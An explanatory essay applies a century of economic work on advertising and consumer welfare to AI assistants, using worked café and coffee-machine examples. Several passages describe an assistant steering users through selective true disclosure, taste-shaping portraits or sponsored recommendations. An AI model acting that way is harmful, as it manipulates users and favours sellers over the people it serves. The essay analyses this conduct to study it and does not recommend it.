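# Telling informative influence from persuasive influence by AI assistants

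## What is the difference between informing and persuading?

An AI assistant can change what a person chooses by changing what they believe about the options or what they want. Economists call the first informative influence and the second persuasive influence. Economists, and later lawyers, have argued about the distinction for roughly a century, nearly always in the context of advertising. The distinction matters because better knowledge usually helps people get what they already want, but when their wants change, there is no obvious standard for judging whether they are better off.

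A user who drinks two espressos a day is considering a $600 coffee machine and asks an assistant what to buy. The assistant might compare it with a $250 machine that makes the same coffee. It might instead describe the $600 machine's owners as people who take their mornings slowly and like well-made things. Or it might truthfully say that the $600 machine has a steel body, heats up in under a minute and comes with a five-year guarantee, without mentioning the $250 machine.

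The comparison changes the user's beliefs. The user still wants good coffee for little money, and now knows where to get it. The portrait contains almost nothing about the machine, and if it works, the user comes away wanting to be a certain sort of person, or wanting it more than before. That is a change in tastes, meaning what a person values and how much (economists also say "preferences"). The list of merits changes only beliefs, and each belief it adds is true, yet the user may spend an extra $350 on the same coffee. This is selective disclosure, which means saying only true things, chosen so that the listener reaches the conclusion the speaker wants. A plain lie about the machine would also change beliefs. So whether influence is informative or persuasive doesn't depend on whether the claims are true or whether the result is good for the user.

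Such requests are already common. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, though only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

### Demand, elasticity and surplus

A demand curve shows how many units buyers would buy at each price. Suppose five people would pay at most $800, $700, $600, $500 and $400 for the more expensive machine. At $600, three of them buy it. Consumer surplus is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus the price. Here it is $200, $100 and $0 for the three buyers, or $300 in total.

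Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers react to price: the percentage of sales a seller loses for each 1% rise. If a 10% rise drives away 20% of sales, the elasticity is 2. Economists call demand "more elastic" when buyers leave more readily. A seller with some control over price earns most by setting it so that

(price − cost of one more unit) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity.

If the machine costs $300 to make and the elasticity is 2, the most profitable price is $600. That price would be $900 if the elasticity were 1.5, and $375 if it were 5. Much of the dispute about advertising and prices is over whether advertising raises or lowers the elasticity. We can't tell from sales alone, since the comparison and the portrait can each raise sales of the machine they favour.

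### Three views of advertising

Bagwell (2003) begins *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, a survey of the field, by asking why consumers respond to advertising at all. Nineteenth-century economists wrote little about advertising, partly because their standard theory assumed that buyers have fixed tastes and perfect information, and such buyers have no reason to respond to it. To explain the response, economists who hold the persuasive view drop the assumption of fixed tastes, while those who hold the informative view drop the assumption of perfect information. Economists who hold the complementary view keep tastes fixed and treat the advertisement as something the buyer enjoys along with the product.

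| View | What advertising does | Demand for the product | Prices | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | Changes tastes and creates loyalty to a brand | Grows and becomes less elastic | Higher | New firms struggle to enter |
| Informative | Tells buyers what exists, what it costs and how good it is | Becomes more elastic | Lower | New firms enter more easily |
| Complementary | Makes the product more enjoyable, for instance by adding prestige | Grows; elasticity could move either way | No single prediction | Even a firm with no control over price may advertise |

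On the complementary view, perhaps the user always cared about prestige, and the portrait made the $600 machine a better source of it. George Stigler and Gary Becker set out this approach in 1977, and Becker and Kevin Murphy developed a related version in 1993. It is hard to refute because, as Bagwell notes, its predictions often depend on assumptions about a part of the buyer's enjoyment that nobody can observe.

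### From Marshall to Nelson

Most of the following history comes from Bagwell's survey. Alfred Marshall, in work of 1890 and 1919, separated constructive advertising, which informs people about what is for sale, where and with what qualities, from combative advertising, which uses repetition to take customers from a rival. He thought much of combative advertising was a waste. His distinction does not quite match the later one between informing and persuading, because he sorted advertisements partly by their effect on rival firms, and a firm can take a rival's customers by telling them something useful.

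Edward Chamberlin brought advertising into formal theory in 1933. He allowed that it could make demand more elastic by giving buyers price information, or less elastic by creating new wants. He added two effects that don't depend on changing what buyers know or want. The cost of advertising pushes prices up, but advertising may also push them down by letting a firm produce more cheaply on a larger scale. Chamberlin concluded that theory alone could not determine the net effect.

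Other economists of the period were more hostile to advertising. Dorothea Braithwaite argued in 1928 that it rearranges buyers' valuations and leads them to buy the wrong quantities. She showed that a monopolist's advertising could raise consumer surplus, judged by buyers' earlier tastes, only if the price fell. She also thought that an established firm's reputation forces newcomers to spend even more on advertising than the firm had spent. Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1950 that because buyers do not pay separately for advertising, no market shows how much of it they want, and that any information they do get comes from an interested party. He judged most advertising persuasive and expected it to favour large firms, which can afford more of it.

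*The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) starts from buyers' ignorance of prices. In February 1959, Chicago dealers were asking from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same model of Chevrolet. A buyer who asks around finds a lower price on average, but each enquiry takes time and saves less than the one before. If half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3, a buyer who tries one seller expects to pay $2.50. Trying two lowers the expected price to $2.25, and trying three lowers it to about $2.13. Advertised prices spare buyers most of this work, and Stigler estimated that perhaps 25,000 people would read a $5 newspaper advertisement.

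Stigler's algebra connects this to elasticity. Under competition, the elasticity a seller faces is the buyer's own elasticity plus roughly the number of sellers the buyer checks. With an elasticity of 2 and three sellers checked, the total is about 5, and the price in the coffee-machine example drops from $600 to $375. Stigler argued that even a monopolist cannot "exploit ignorance as he exploits desire", because people do not buy what they have never heard of. The argument has a large gap, which Stigler acknowledged, because it assumes that all sellers offer the same good and leaves out quality. A monopolist who gains by telling people that a machine exists may not gain by telling them that its pump wears out.

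Lester Telser studied the dispute empirically in 1964. Across 42 consumer-goods industries, he found only a very weak link between heavy advertising and the dominance of a few firms. In food, soap and cosmetics, market shares shifted more where firms advertised more. William Comanor and Thomas Wilson responded that profit was a better measure of market power, and they found that profits were higher where advertising was heavier across 41 consumer-goods industries. But firms with high profit margins have more reason to advertise, so causation could run in either direction.

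Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that even advertisements with no evident content inform buyers indirectly. He distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before purchase, such as a coffee machine's size, from experience qualities, which show only in use, such as the taste of a bag of beans. Suppose two roasters could each spend $1 million on a campaign that wins 100,000 first-time buyers, at a profit of $4 a bag. First purchases bring in $400,000, so the campaign breaks even only if those buyers each buy an average of 1.5 more bags. Only the roaster with good beans can expect that, so the spending is a signal of quality even if the advertisement shows nothing except a sunrise. Nelson also argued that advertising is informative because efficient firms, which offer better deals, gain most from extra sales, and because firms aim their advertising at the people most likely to enjoy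 the product.

Nelson's buyers don't need to work any of this out. If they respond to advertising, the firms with the best offers have the most to gain from it, so the response turns out to be sensible. In 1978 Richard Schmalensee pointed out a weakness in this argument. If bad beans are cheaper to produce, the bad roaster earns more on every sale and may gain more from the campaign. A good roaster might also signal quality through price.

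The evidence since then has been mixed. After the United States banned television advertising for cigarettes in 1970, market shares became more stable and the leading brands stopped losing share, which suggests that advertising had been helping their challengers. By contrast, a study of business units found that advertising made later demand less elastic for firms that charged above their industry's average. Bagwell concludes that no single view holds in all settings. Lanotte and Rossi (2014), in *Information versus persuasion*, go further and attribute the opposition between the views mainly to economists' difficulty in explaining how advertising relates to changes in preferences.

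### What carries over to an assistant

Stigler's argument applies best to AI assistants. An assistant can check forty coffee machines at a dozen shops with little effort, while Stigler's buyer had to search on foot. It can also consider quality, which Stigler left out. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) adds that a dialogue may help users put vague preferences into words. This is a benefit, but it makes informing harder to distinguish from persuading. Someone who has never thought about coffee machines may have no settled preferences about them, in which case it is hard to tell whether the assistant helped them discover what they wanted or led them to want it.

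Other parts of the old analysis fit assistants less well. An advertisement interrupts people, while an assistant answers a question the user asked, and the user will probably take the answer as advice. People can scroll past an ordinary online advertisement or block it. Salvi and colleagues stress that in a conversation, the same model answers the question, picks the products and writes the descriptions.

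An assistant also adapts to each user. A magazine advertiser in 1950 showed every reader the same page, which an economist could study. An assistant can give one user the comparison and the next user the portrait, so there is no single message to examine, and an economist can learn little about either conversation from price changes across the market. Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring also makes a message more effective. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies that found gains of about three percentage points and others that found small or no effects.

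*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers. According to *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026), these advertisements were introduced as a separate sponsored unit below the chat, and OpenAI matched them to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats. A century of work on advertising applies to this unit with little change, but it applies less readily to the assistant's answer above it. Nelson's signal depends on a seller's visible spending, whereas a warm sentence about a machine costs almost nothing to generate and does not reveal whether anybody paid for it. Persuasive influence also does not require a sponsor, since the portrait could change what the user wants even if no seller had any part in it.

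The last difference, which may be the largest, is that people ask assistants about choices between options that nobody sells, such as whether to take a job in another city, how to vote, and how much they owe their parents. An answer can change what people value in these matters, just as it can change their taste in kitchen equipment. But without prices, economists can't observe a demand curve or calculate consumer surplus, so they lack the indirect evidence they drew from prices, profits and market shares.

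### A wider use of "persuasion"

Much AI research uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour. In the studies that Bengio and colleagues review, researchers generally ask people how far they agree with a statement, show them AI-written text or let them talk with a model, and ask again. In one study, conversations with a model lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. In another, people's beliefs about trivia answers moved by 17 points after they talked with an AI system and by 9 after they talked with other people. An economist would call both results changes in belief, and neither shows that anyone came to want something different.

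Salvi and colleagues use "persuasion" in another way. Their "persuasion rate" is the share of participants who chose a sponsored book, and in some conditions a model had been instructed to promote such books. The rate measures steering, which is when an assistant favours an option for a reason other than how well it suits the user. It doesn't distinguish participants who chose a book after learning something true about the plot from those who chose it after coming to want to be the kind of person who reads it. Some writers on AI also contrast manipulation with "rational persuasion", by which they mean honest argument that leaves people authentically endorsing their new beliefs. An economist would classify most of this as information.

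## Whose tastes count when influence changes them?

If an influence changes a buyer's tastes, the same purchase has one value under the old tastes and another under the new, so calculating consumer surplus requires choosing which tastes to use. Some economists use the earlier-tastes standard, judging the outcomes before and after the influence by the person's earlier tastes. Others use the later-tastes standard, judging both outcomes by the later tastes. Still others use a changing standard, judging the earlier outcome by the earlier tastes and the later outcome by the later tastes.

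### Braithwaite's result

Suppose a regular customer at a town's only café has the demand curve P = 10 − Q, where P is the price of a cup of coffee in dollars and Q is the number of cups she buys in a week. Her first cup of the week is worth $9.50 to her, her second $8.50, and each further cup a dollar less. (These are averages over each cup, since her demand curve slopes down continuously.) At $6 she buys four cups. They are worth $32 to her and she pays $24, so her surplus is $8.

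Now some influence makes every cup worth $4 more to her, so her demand becomes P = 14 − Q. At $6 she buys eight cups. By her earlier tastes, the four extra cups are worth $5.50, $4.50, $3.50 and $2.50, or $16 altogether, but she pays $24 for them, a loss of $8.

A lower price could make up for this, but $5 would not be low enough. At that price she would have bought five cups even without the influence, and the saving would have left her $4.50 better off than at the start. With the influence she buys nine, and by her earlier tastes the four extra cups are worth $8 less to her than she pays for them, so she is still down $3.50. The $8 loss is the same at any price in this example, so the café would have to charge about $4.34 for the saving to cover it.

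Braithwaite's 1928 result generalizes this. As Bagwell presents it, the buyer gains from a price cut on the units she truly wants, but loses on the units she buys only because of the advertising. Without a price cut she only loses, and even with one her loss can exceed her gain. The proof depends on treating the buyer's tastes before the advertising as her true ones, and it leaves out what the seller earns.

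### Dixit and Norman add the seller

In *Advertising and Welfare* (1976, published in a journal in 1978), Dixit and Norman counted the seller's profit. They declined to say which tastes were the true ones and required only that an economist use the same tastes to judge both outcomes.

Suppose each cup costs the café $2 to make. Before any campaign, the café's most profitable price is $6, at which it sells four cups and earns $4 on each, or $16 in total. A $12 campaign then moves the customer's demand to P = 14 − Q. The most profitable price is now $8, at which she buys six cups. The café earns $6 on each, or $36 in total, and keeps $24 after paying for the campaign, which is $8 more than before.

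The six cups are worth $42 by her earlier tastes and $66 by her later tastes. The four cups she used to buy are worth $48 by her later tastes.

| Standard | Her surplus before (4 cups at $6) | Her surplus after (6 cups at $8) | Change for her | Change in profit | Change in total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tastes | 32 − 24 = 8 | 42 − 48 = −6 | −14 | +8 | **−6** |
| Later tastes | 48 − 24 = 24 | 66 − 48 = 18 | −6 | +8 | **+2** |
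| Changing | 32 − 24 = 8 | 66 − 48 = 18 | +10 | +8 | **+18** |

The totals are easier to understand if we leave out money that only changes hands. The customer pays $2 more for each of the four cups she was already buying, but the $8 she loses goes to the café, so the total doesn't change. That leaves the two extra cups, which together cost $4 to make, and the campaign, which cost $12. By her earlier tastes the extra cups are worth $10, so the total is 10 − 4 − 12 = −6. By her later tastes they are worth $18, so the total is 18 − 4 − 12 = 2. Under the changing standard, the campaign's benefits also include making each of her original four cups worth $4 more, which adds $16 and brings the total to $18.

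Even by her earlier tastes, the extra cups are worth more than they cost to make. She valued them at $5.50 and $4.50, and the café could have made each for $2, but its monopoly price kept her from buying them. Persuading people to buy more from a monopolist therefore does some incidental good, though here that good is smaller than the cost of the campaign.

### Why the two fixed standards agree for small changes

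The totals on the earlier and later standards differ by $8, which is the $4 rise in what a cup is worth multiplied by the two extra cups. If the campaign raised the worth of a cup by only 40 cents, the customer would buy a fifth of a cup more, and the totals would differ by 8 cents. The disagreement is a hundredth as large when the campaign's effect is a tenth as large, because both the rise in worth and the number of extra cups shrink.

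The transfer from customer to café shrinks more slowly. The price would rise by 20 cents on four cups, for a transfer of 80 cents, a tenth of the original $8. So for a small enough campaign, it hardly matters whose tastes an economist uses, but the transfer still matters a good deal. The café counts it as a gain, while an economist adding up everybody's gains and losses does not. The café's reward therefore exceeds the social gain by roughly the size of the transfer, whichever tastes the economist uses. This is why Dixit and Norman could say that profitability is necessary but not sufficient for a small amount of such advertising to be socially desirable.

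Their better-known result is that a monopolist advertises too much whenever advertising raises its price, whether judged by earlier or later tastes. The +2 in the table is consistent with this result, because a campaign can be better than no campaign and still be too large. Suppose making each cup worth $2 more costs the café $3, and the cost grows with the square of the effect, so that $4 more costs $12. The café then earns most from the $12 campaign. In the comparison below, "later tastes" means the tastes the $12 campaign would produce.

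| Campaign | Price | Cups | Change in profit | Total, earlier tastes | Total, later tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $7 | 5 | +6 | +0.50 | +4.50 |
| $12 | $8 | 6 | +8 | −6 | +2 |

The café runs the larger campaign even though the smaller one is better by both sets of tastes. The smaller one is better because, in general, a seller at its most profitable level of advertising loses almost no profit by advertising slightly less, while its customers gain from the lower price.

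Dixit and Norman found an even stronger case that advertising is excessive when several firms compete. Bagwell explains that a firm with rivals also gains by taking their customers, which benefits the firm far more than anyone else, so advertising may be excessive even when it lowers prices.

Tremblay and Tremblay (2012) collect mixed evidence on how often advertising raises prices in *Advertising and Welfare*, a textbook chapter with the same title as Dixit and Norman's paper. In 1972 Lee Benham found that eyeglasses cost $37.48 on average in American states that banned advertising for them and $17.98 in states that did not. Yet across 23 food items, national brands cost 40% more than store brands, although expert tasters judged most of the pairs to be of similar quality. Both findings could be right, because banning all advertising may raise prices by leaving buyers ignorant, while a little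 more advertising in a market that already has plenty may raise them too. The theorem applies only in the second situation.

### Which view of advertising justifies which standard

Dixit and Norman could avoid choosing a standard because they were looking at small changes. A large change requires choosing one, and Tremblay and Tremblay make that choice depend on what the advertising did.

If the campaign persuaded the customer, they use her earlier tastes. Her wish for a fifth and sixth cup came from the campaign, so satisfying it doesn't count as a benefit. If the campaign informed her, they use her later tastes, because she now understands what she was buying all along. In their example, people who eat broccoli without knowing that it is healthy still get the health benefit, so an economist should count that benefit both before and after they learn about it. This is why, in the café example,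 four cups at $6 count as a surplus of $24 under the later standard rather than $8. True and useful information can therefore leave a buyer worse off, because she was already getting the benefit and the campaign mostly raised the price.

The changing standard fits the complementary view, on which tastes stay fixed and the advertisement adds something to the product. If the campaign made the café a more glamorous place to sit, then the customer used to get $8 of enjoyment beyond what she paid and now gets $18, so she has gained $10. The name is slightly misleading here, since only the product has changed. If her tastes changed, the same subtraction compares numbers on two different scales. Making people want more intensely what they already had would count as a large benefit, and a smoker who stopped wanting cigarettes would count as worse off.

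Both earlier and later tastes give awkward results when used as a fixed standard. Judging by earlier tastes implies that someone who slowly learns to love a kind of music mostly wasted the money they spent on concerts along the way. Judging by later tastes tends to favor any influence strong enough to change what someone wants, because the influencer has shaped the tastes used to judge it. An economist might instead ask whether the person, properly informed, approves of the change, but surplus calculations don't measure approval.

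The choice of whose tastes to count can matter more than any of the measurements. *The Welfare Effect of Advertising Restrictions in the U.S. Cigarette Industry* (Farr, Tremblay and Tremblay, 2001) estimated the effects of lifting U.S. restrictions on cigarette advertising. Tremblay and Tremblay report that cigarette makers would lose $1,920 million because prices would fall, worse health would cost other people $1,460 million, and broadcasters' audiences would gain $630 million from programmes funded by the advertising. These three figures are the same under every view of advertising. The gain to smokers, excluding damage to their own health, is $2,490 million if the advertising persuades, $2,920 million if it informs and $7,710 million if it creates an image that smokers value. The total is therefore −$250 million, +$170 million or +$4,970 million.

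Tremblay and Tremblay try to settle the matter by weighting the totals. In surveys, about 70% of consumers say they believe advertising persuades people to buy things they do not want, so Tremblay and Tremblay treat 70% of cigarette advertising as persuasive and the rest as informative. The weighted total is negative, which favours keeping the restrictions. But the surveys measured how many people hold this belief, not how much advertising fits it. The result is also sensitive to the weights. If just 5% of the advertising created a valued image and the rest persuaded, the total would be about zero.

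### When the price does not move

An assistant that talks one user into liking something usually doesn't change the shop's price. To do the accounting for this case, we can assume that the café's price stays at $6 and that a free conversation with an assistant has the same effect on the customer's tastes as the campaign did. The customer goes from four cups to eight.

If we use her tastes from before the conversation, her surplus falls from $8 to zero, because the eight cups are worth $48 to her and cost $48. If we use her tastes from after it, her surplus rises from $24 to $32. Whether she is $8 worse off or $8 better off depends only on which tastes we use.

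This would happen with any demand curve. At $6 she could afford either four or eight cups, both before and after the conversation. She chose four before it and eight after. If she chooses well by the tastes she has at the time, four cups are better for her by her earlier tastes and eight are better by her later ones. So when an influence changes a person's tastes and choice but not their options, the two standards give opposite answers about whether it helped. The argument doesn't depend on prices, so it also covers a user who asks an assistant about taking a job in another city and comes away caring more about adventure and less about being near family.

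Dixit and Norman's result doesn't help here because it depends on the transfer from buyer to seller, and with no price rise there is no transfer. Tremblay and Tremblay work out that, on Dixit and Norman's assumptions, a monopolist whose advertising leaves the price unchanged advertises the right amount. But that conclusion is about the last dollar of a seller's budget, and it follows because the assumptions give no value to the change in tastes itself. A user can't learn from it whether the assistant did her any good.

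Adding the café's profit doesn't settle the question either. The café sells four more cups at a margin of $4, so it earns $16 more, and total welfare rises by $8 judged by the user's earlier tastes and by $24 judged by her later ones. People expect an assistant to work for its user, so the café's gain is a poor defence of advice that cost her $8 by her earlier tastes, though the higher total might satisfy someone who cares only about total welfare.

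Price changes can make the two standards agree again about the customer. Compared with four cups at $6, the new situation is worse for her by both sets of tastes if the café charges more than about $7.07, and better by both if it charges less than about $4.34. Between those prices, including at $6, the standards conflict. Steedman, in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, describes an even clearer case of agreement. One group of traders uses up some of its own goods to promote what it sells, and the promotion improves the terms on which it trades with a second group. The promoters end up with more of both goods than before. Since the total is fixed and the promotion has used some of it, the second group must end up with less of both, which leaves them worse off by their old tastes, their new tastes or any other ordinary tastes.

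That suggests a limited test for assistants that avoids the dispute over tastes. If a user ends up paying more for the same thing, or getting less of everything they care about, the influence has hurt them by either standard. The test would catch an assistant that sent users to a more expensive shop for an identical machine, but it would miss the more interesting cases, in which the user gets something different and now prefers it.

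The agreement for small changes can also mislead when influence comes in many small steps. Suppose the assistant raises what a cup is worth to the customer by 10 cents in each of forty conversations, and the price stays at $6. Judged by the tastes she held just before each conversation, she loses half a cent each time, or 20 cents in total, but judged by the tastes she held before the first conversation, she loses $8. Someone who checked each step only against the one before it would find almost nothing wrong. Bagwell notes a related point in Dixit and Norman's work. If an economist measures the last part of a campaign by the tastes people had before any advertising, the distortion no longer becomes negligible, and the case that the seller advertises too much becomes stronger.

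If an assistant pushes millions of users towards the same product, the seller will probably notice and charge more, so the price is no longer fixed and Dixit and Norman's transfer returns. The customer who used to spend $24 a week at the café and now spends $48 also has $24 less for other things. Alston, Chalfant and Piggott (1997), in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, point out that with a fixed budget, advertising that raises demand for one good must lower demand for at least one other, and they warn that studies of a single market are likely to mislead. The café sums value each dollar she would have spent elsewhere at a dollar, so they miss part of the effect if the conversations also made her care less about what she gave up.

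### Shapiro on the other buyers

The examples so far have involved one customer. Shapiro (1980), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, argued that Dixit and Norman's conclusion about later tastes fails when there is more than one. Their method assumes that before the advertising, the goods were already going to the people who would value them most afterwards. In general this isn't true, so Dixit and Norman left out the benefit of moving the goods to those people.

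Suppose a café has two customers. Before a campaign, Ann would pay up to $8 for one cup a week and Ben would pay up to $3, so the café charges $8 and sells one cup, to Ann. After the campaign, Ann would pay $9 and Ben would pay $15, and the café earns most by charging $9 and selling to both. Judged by the customers' later tastes, the campaign raised the buyers' surplus by $5. Ann's cup before the campaign was worth $9 to her by those tastes, which gives a surplus of 9 − 8 = $1, and the surplus afterwards is 24 − 18 = $6. An economist who uses the market's later demand curve would instead find that the surplus fell by $1, from 15 − 8 = $7 to $6. That curve puts the most valuable cup first, so the one cup sold before the campaign counts as worth $15, as if Ben had drunk it.

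With this correction, a campaign that raises the price is no longer always bad by the later-tastes standard. The correction doesn't affect the earlier-tastes standard, because by those tastes the café was already selling to the right person.

In *Product Differentiation and Imperfect Information*, a paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Shapiro (1982) also argues that a firm has too little reason to inform people who have never heard of its product, because it collects the revenue but not the consumer surplus. Suppose a second person has the regular customer's original demand but doesn't know the café exists. Once she hears of it, she buys four cups at $6. The café makes $16 and she gains $8, for a total of $24. If reaching her costs $20, the café won't do it, although the message would be worth more than it costs. The message changes nobody's tastes, and the price stays at $6 because she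 responds to price just as the regular customer originally did.

This is the best case for an assistant that tells people about things they would not have found. The case weakens if the seller can set a different price for each person. Bagwell observes that a monopolist who can do this may capture the surplus its advertising creates, and would then advertise closer to the right amount. The café would then pay to reach the new customer, but it could also take most of her $8. Similarly, if an assistant knew a lot about its users and shared it with sellers, people could hear about what suits them but gain very little from it.

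The argument excuses advertising only to the extent that the advertising tells people something new. In *Advertising's Elusive Economic Rationale*, Driver accepts the logic but thinks most advertising isn't informative, and cites a finding that only one in five magazine advertisements gives a price. Shapiro himself left the question open in the 1982 paper. He called the power to change tastes a fundamental reason to expect too much advertising, and reported no consensus among economists on how the opposing effects balance.

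### Fisher and McGowan on the existing buyer

Fisher and McGowan (1979), in another comment titled *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that Dixit and Norman ignore what existing customers may gain. In the café example, the customer already drank four cups, which were worth $32 to her, and after the campaign the same four are worth $48. Dixit and Norman leave out the $16 increase because they use a fixed standard, under which those cups are worth the same before and after. If she enjoys the prestige that the campaign has given the café, the $16 is a real benefit to her, and the café receives none of it.

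The changing standard reverses the conclusion about the size of the campaign. On that standard, the $12 campaign brings a gain of $18. Spending $18.75 to make each cup worth $5 more would raise the total gain to about $20.60, though it would lower the café's profit by 50 cents. So the café advertises too much by either fixed standard and too little by the changing one. Bagwell shows that on the changing standard a monopolist always advertises too little if advertising doesn't raise its price, and may do so even if the price rises.

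In a passage that Alston and colleagues quote, Dixit and Norman (1979) replied that the disagreement was really over "whether advertising is itself an object of preferences" or only shifts preferences over goods, not over their algebra. The $16 belongs in the account if people enjoy the advertising, but not if the advertising only changes what they want from the café. Dixit and Norman expected some people to adopt the first position because they disliked what followed from the second. Becker and Murphy later adopted the first position, but they supported it with a theory.

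The reply is fair, but it requires an economist to know something that is very hard to observe. In blind tests that Tremblay and Tremblay describe, most drinkers could not tell one ordinary American beer from another, but when they tasted the same beer from a labelled and an unlabelled bottle, they generally preferred the labelled one. Tremblay and Tremblay concede that the results could mean either that the label made the beer more enjoyable or that advertising had persuaded the drinkers to prefer a brand. The same ambiguity arises when a user buys the $600 coffee machine after reading the portrait of its owners, since the shop would record the same sale either way.

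## Can the problem be avoided by holding tastes fixed?

The earlier-tastes and later-tastes standards can conflict only if tastes change. Some economists argue that tastes don't change, or at least that we can explain more by assuming they don't. If that is right, nobody has to choose between the two standards, and persuasive influence is not a separate category.

### Tastes like the Rocky Mountains

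Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They thought that attributing new behaviour to new tastes doesn't explain it, since a change of taste could account for anything. They looked instead for changes in incomes and in prices, broadly defined.

In Stigler and Becker's theory, people combine goods such as coffee machines and concert tickets with time, knowledge and skill to produce what they want for its own sake, such as a pleasant morning or social distinction. Stigler and Becker call these things commodities, and the cost of producing one more unit of a commodity is its shadow price. Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it becomes. Stigler and Becker reply that the listener has gained skill, so an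 hour of listening produces more appreciation and the shadow price of appreciation falls. With heroin, past use raises the shadow price of euphoria. A user whose demand for euphoria is inelastic therefore takes more heroin over time while getting less euphoria.

They treat advertising in the same way. In their simplest version,

shadow price = price of the good ÷ amount of the commodity it yields,

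and advertising raises the yield. Suppose the coffee-machine user wants pleasant mornings and expects 1,000 of them from either machine. Each costs 25 cents with the $250 machine and 60 cents with the $600 one. If the portrait of the $600 machine's owners convinces the user that mornings with it would be three times as pleasant, the same amount of pleasure now costs 20 cents. The user buys the expensive machine because something they always wanted seems to have become cheaper.

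But the pleasure may only seem cheaper. Stigler and Becker allow that the knowledge advertising produces may be "real or fancied". Predicted sales are the same either way, but a user who wrongly expects pleasure at 20 cents still pays 60. Their theory replaces the question of whose tastes to use with the question of whether the user's beliefs are true. This helps somewhat, because people can check many beliefs against facts, but the belief that a morning will be three times as pleasant is hard to check.

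In a footnote, Stigler and Becker doubt that informative and persuasive advertising differ at all, and say that any difference must lie in purpose or effect rather than content. They point out that a truthful offer to sell a dollar bill for ten cents is highly persuasive, and that readers of a boast that Napoleon would have won at Waterloo with the company's machine gun at least learn that he didn't have one. This is a good argument against classifying messages by their wording, but not against classifying influence by whether it changes beliefs or tastes, because that is a difference in effect.

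### The advertisement as a good or a bad

*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) keeps tastes fixed without requiring that advertising change what buyers believe. It puts the advertisement itself into the buyer's utility function, the formula economists use to rank everything a person might have. The advertisement and the product are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable, as with films and popcorn. Marginal Revolution's *Did Gary Becker prove that advertising is informative?* (2006) gives the example of Nike shoes, which make their owner cool only if the owner's peers have come to associate Nikes with coolness.

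Becker and Murphy's best argument is that economists should treat advertisements the way they treat other goods with similar effects. *Accounting for Tastes*, a summary from Chicago Booth, at the university where both men taught, presents the argument through examples. People pay to be frightened by horror films, and economists don't conclude that the films have changed viewers' tastes. Expensive restaurants and cars exert social pressure much as advertisements do, yet economists treat them as ordinary goods. One possible answer is that the fright mostly ends with the film, whereas a portrait of the $600 machine's owners may affect what the user wants for years. But Becker and Murphy could reply that the user is still enjoying the image.

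Advertising can harm people even if their tastes are fixed. Becker and Murphy call an advertisement a "bad" if people would have to be paid to accept it, but such an advertisement can still sell the product. They compare these advertisements to divorce and unemployment, which make people less happy and often lead them to drink more. An advertisement might cause envy or guilt that the product then relieves. Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, adds that advertising can work equally well by making people discontented with what they own or by lowering the value of competing products.

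### One purchase, several descriptions

Suppose that before reading the portrait, the user values the $250 machine at $500 and the $600 machine at $750. The surplus would be $250 on the first and $150 on the second, so the user would buy the cheaper one. After reading it, the user would pay $500 more for the expensive machine than for the cheaper one. The price difference is $350, so the user buys the expensive machine. Each of the following descriptions fits that purchase.

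| What the portrait did | Value of the cheap machine | Value of the expensive machine | Change in the user's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a taste: the user now cares more about slow mornings | $500 | $750 by earlier tastes, $1,000 by later | −$100 or +$150 |
| Gave a true belief: the machine provides something the user always wanted | $500 | $1,000 | +$150 |
| Gave a false belief to the same effect | $500 | $750, though the user expects $1,000 | −$100 |
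| Added a pleasure: the user enjoys the image along with the coffee | $500 | $1,000 | +$150 |
| Spoiled the alternative: the cheap machine now feels shabby | $250 | $750 | −$100 |

Asking the user how much more they would pay for the expensive machine wouldn't distinguish these cases any better than the shop's records do, because the user would answer $500 in each case.

There is a general reason for this. An economist can write the user's satisfaction as a formula that depends on both the machine and the portrait. Tastes have changed if the economist treats the portrait as something that alters the formula, but they are fixed if the economist treats it as one more thing the user consumes. Both readings predict the same purchases. They differ only over whether the user is better off with the portrait than without it, and the user never chose between the two.

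The economist Bernheim gives a similar example. Suppose people choose the most noticeable option among those that are good enough. Someone else could swap the labels "noticeable" and "good" and say that people choose the best option among those that are noticeable enough. Both descriptions predict the same choices, but they differ on which options are good for people. Economists can sometimes tell such descriptions apart with richer data than sales records.

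### What would count against fixed tastes?

Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their thesis directly. They call it "trivial" in one sense, since it only recommends applying standard economic logic as widely as possible, and they ask to be judged by how useful the results are. But an economist can always explain a choice by inventing another commodity. If the portrait sells the machine, the economist can say the user wanted self-respect, and if it doesn't, that the user wanted something else. The theory does predict that people will want less of a commodity when its shadow price rises, but to test this, an economist would need to know how much self-respect a coffee machine gives the user.

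Becker and Murphy's version is easier to test, because complementarity has to work in both directions. If advertisements make a product more valuable, having more of the product must make its advertisements more valuable. They cite a study in which people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after buying it. This fits their version, but people who wanted reassurance about an expensive decision would do the same.

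Tuchman, Nair and Gardete (2014), in *Complementarities in Consumption and the Consumer Demand for Advertising*, tested the prediction on a packaged household product. Their data covered more than 100,000 purchases and about 1.5 million exposures to television advertisements, including how much of each advertisement stayed on the screen. Households that had bought more of a brand skipped less of its advertising. Some households may simply have liked both the brand and its advertisements, so the researchers also used price changes. A low price leads a household to buy more but shouldn't directly affect whether it enjoys an advertisement later. The results still pointed to complementarity.

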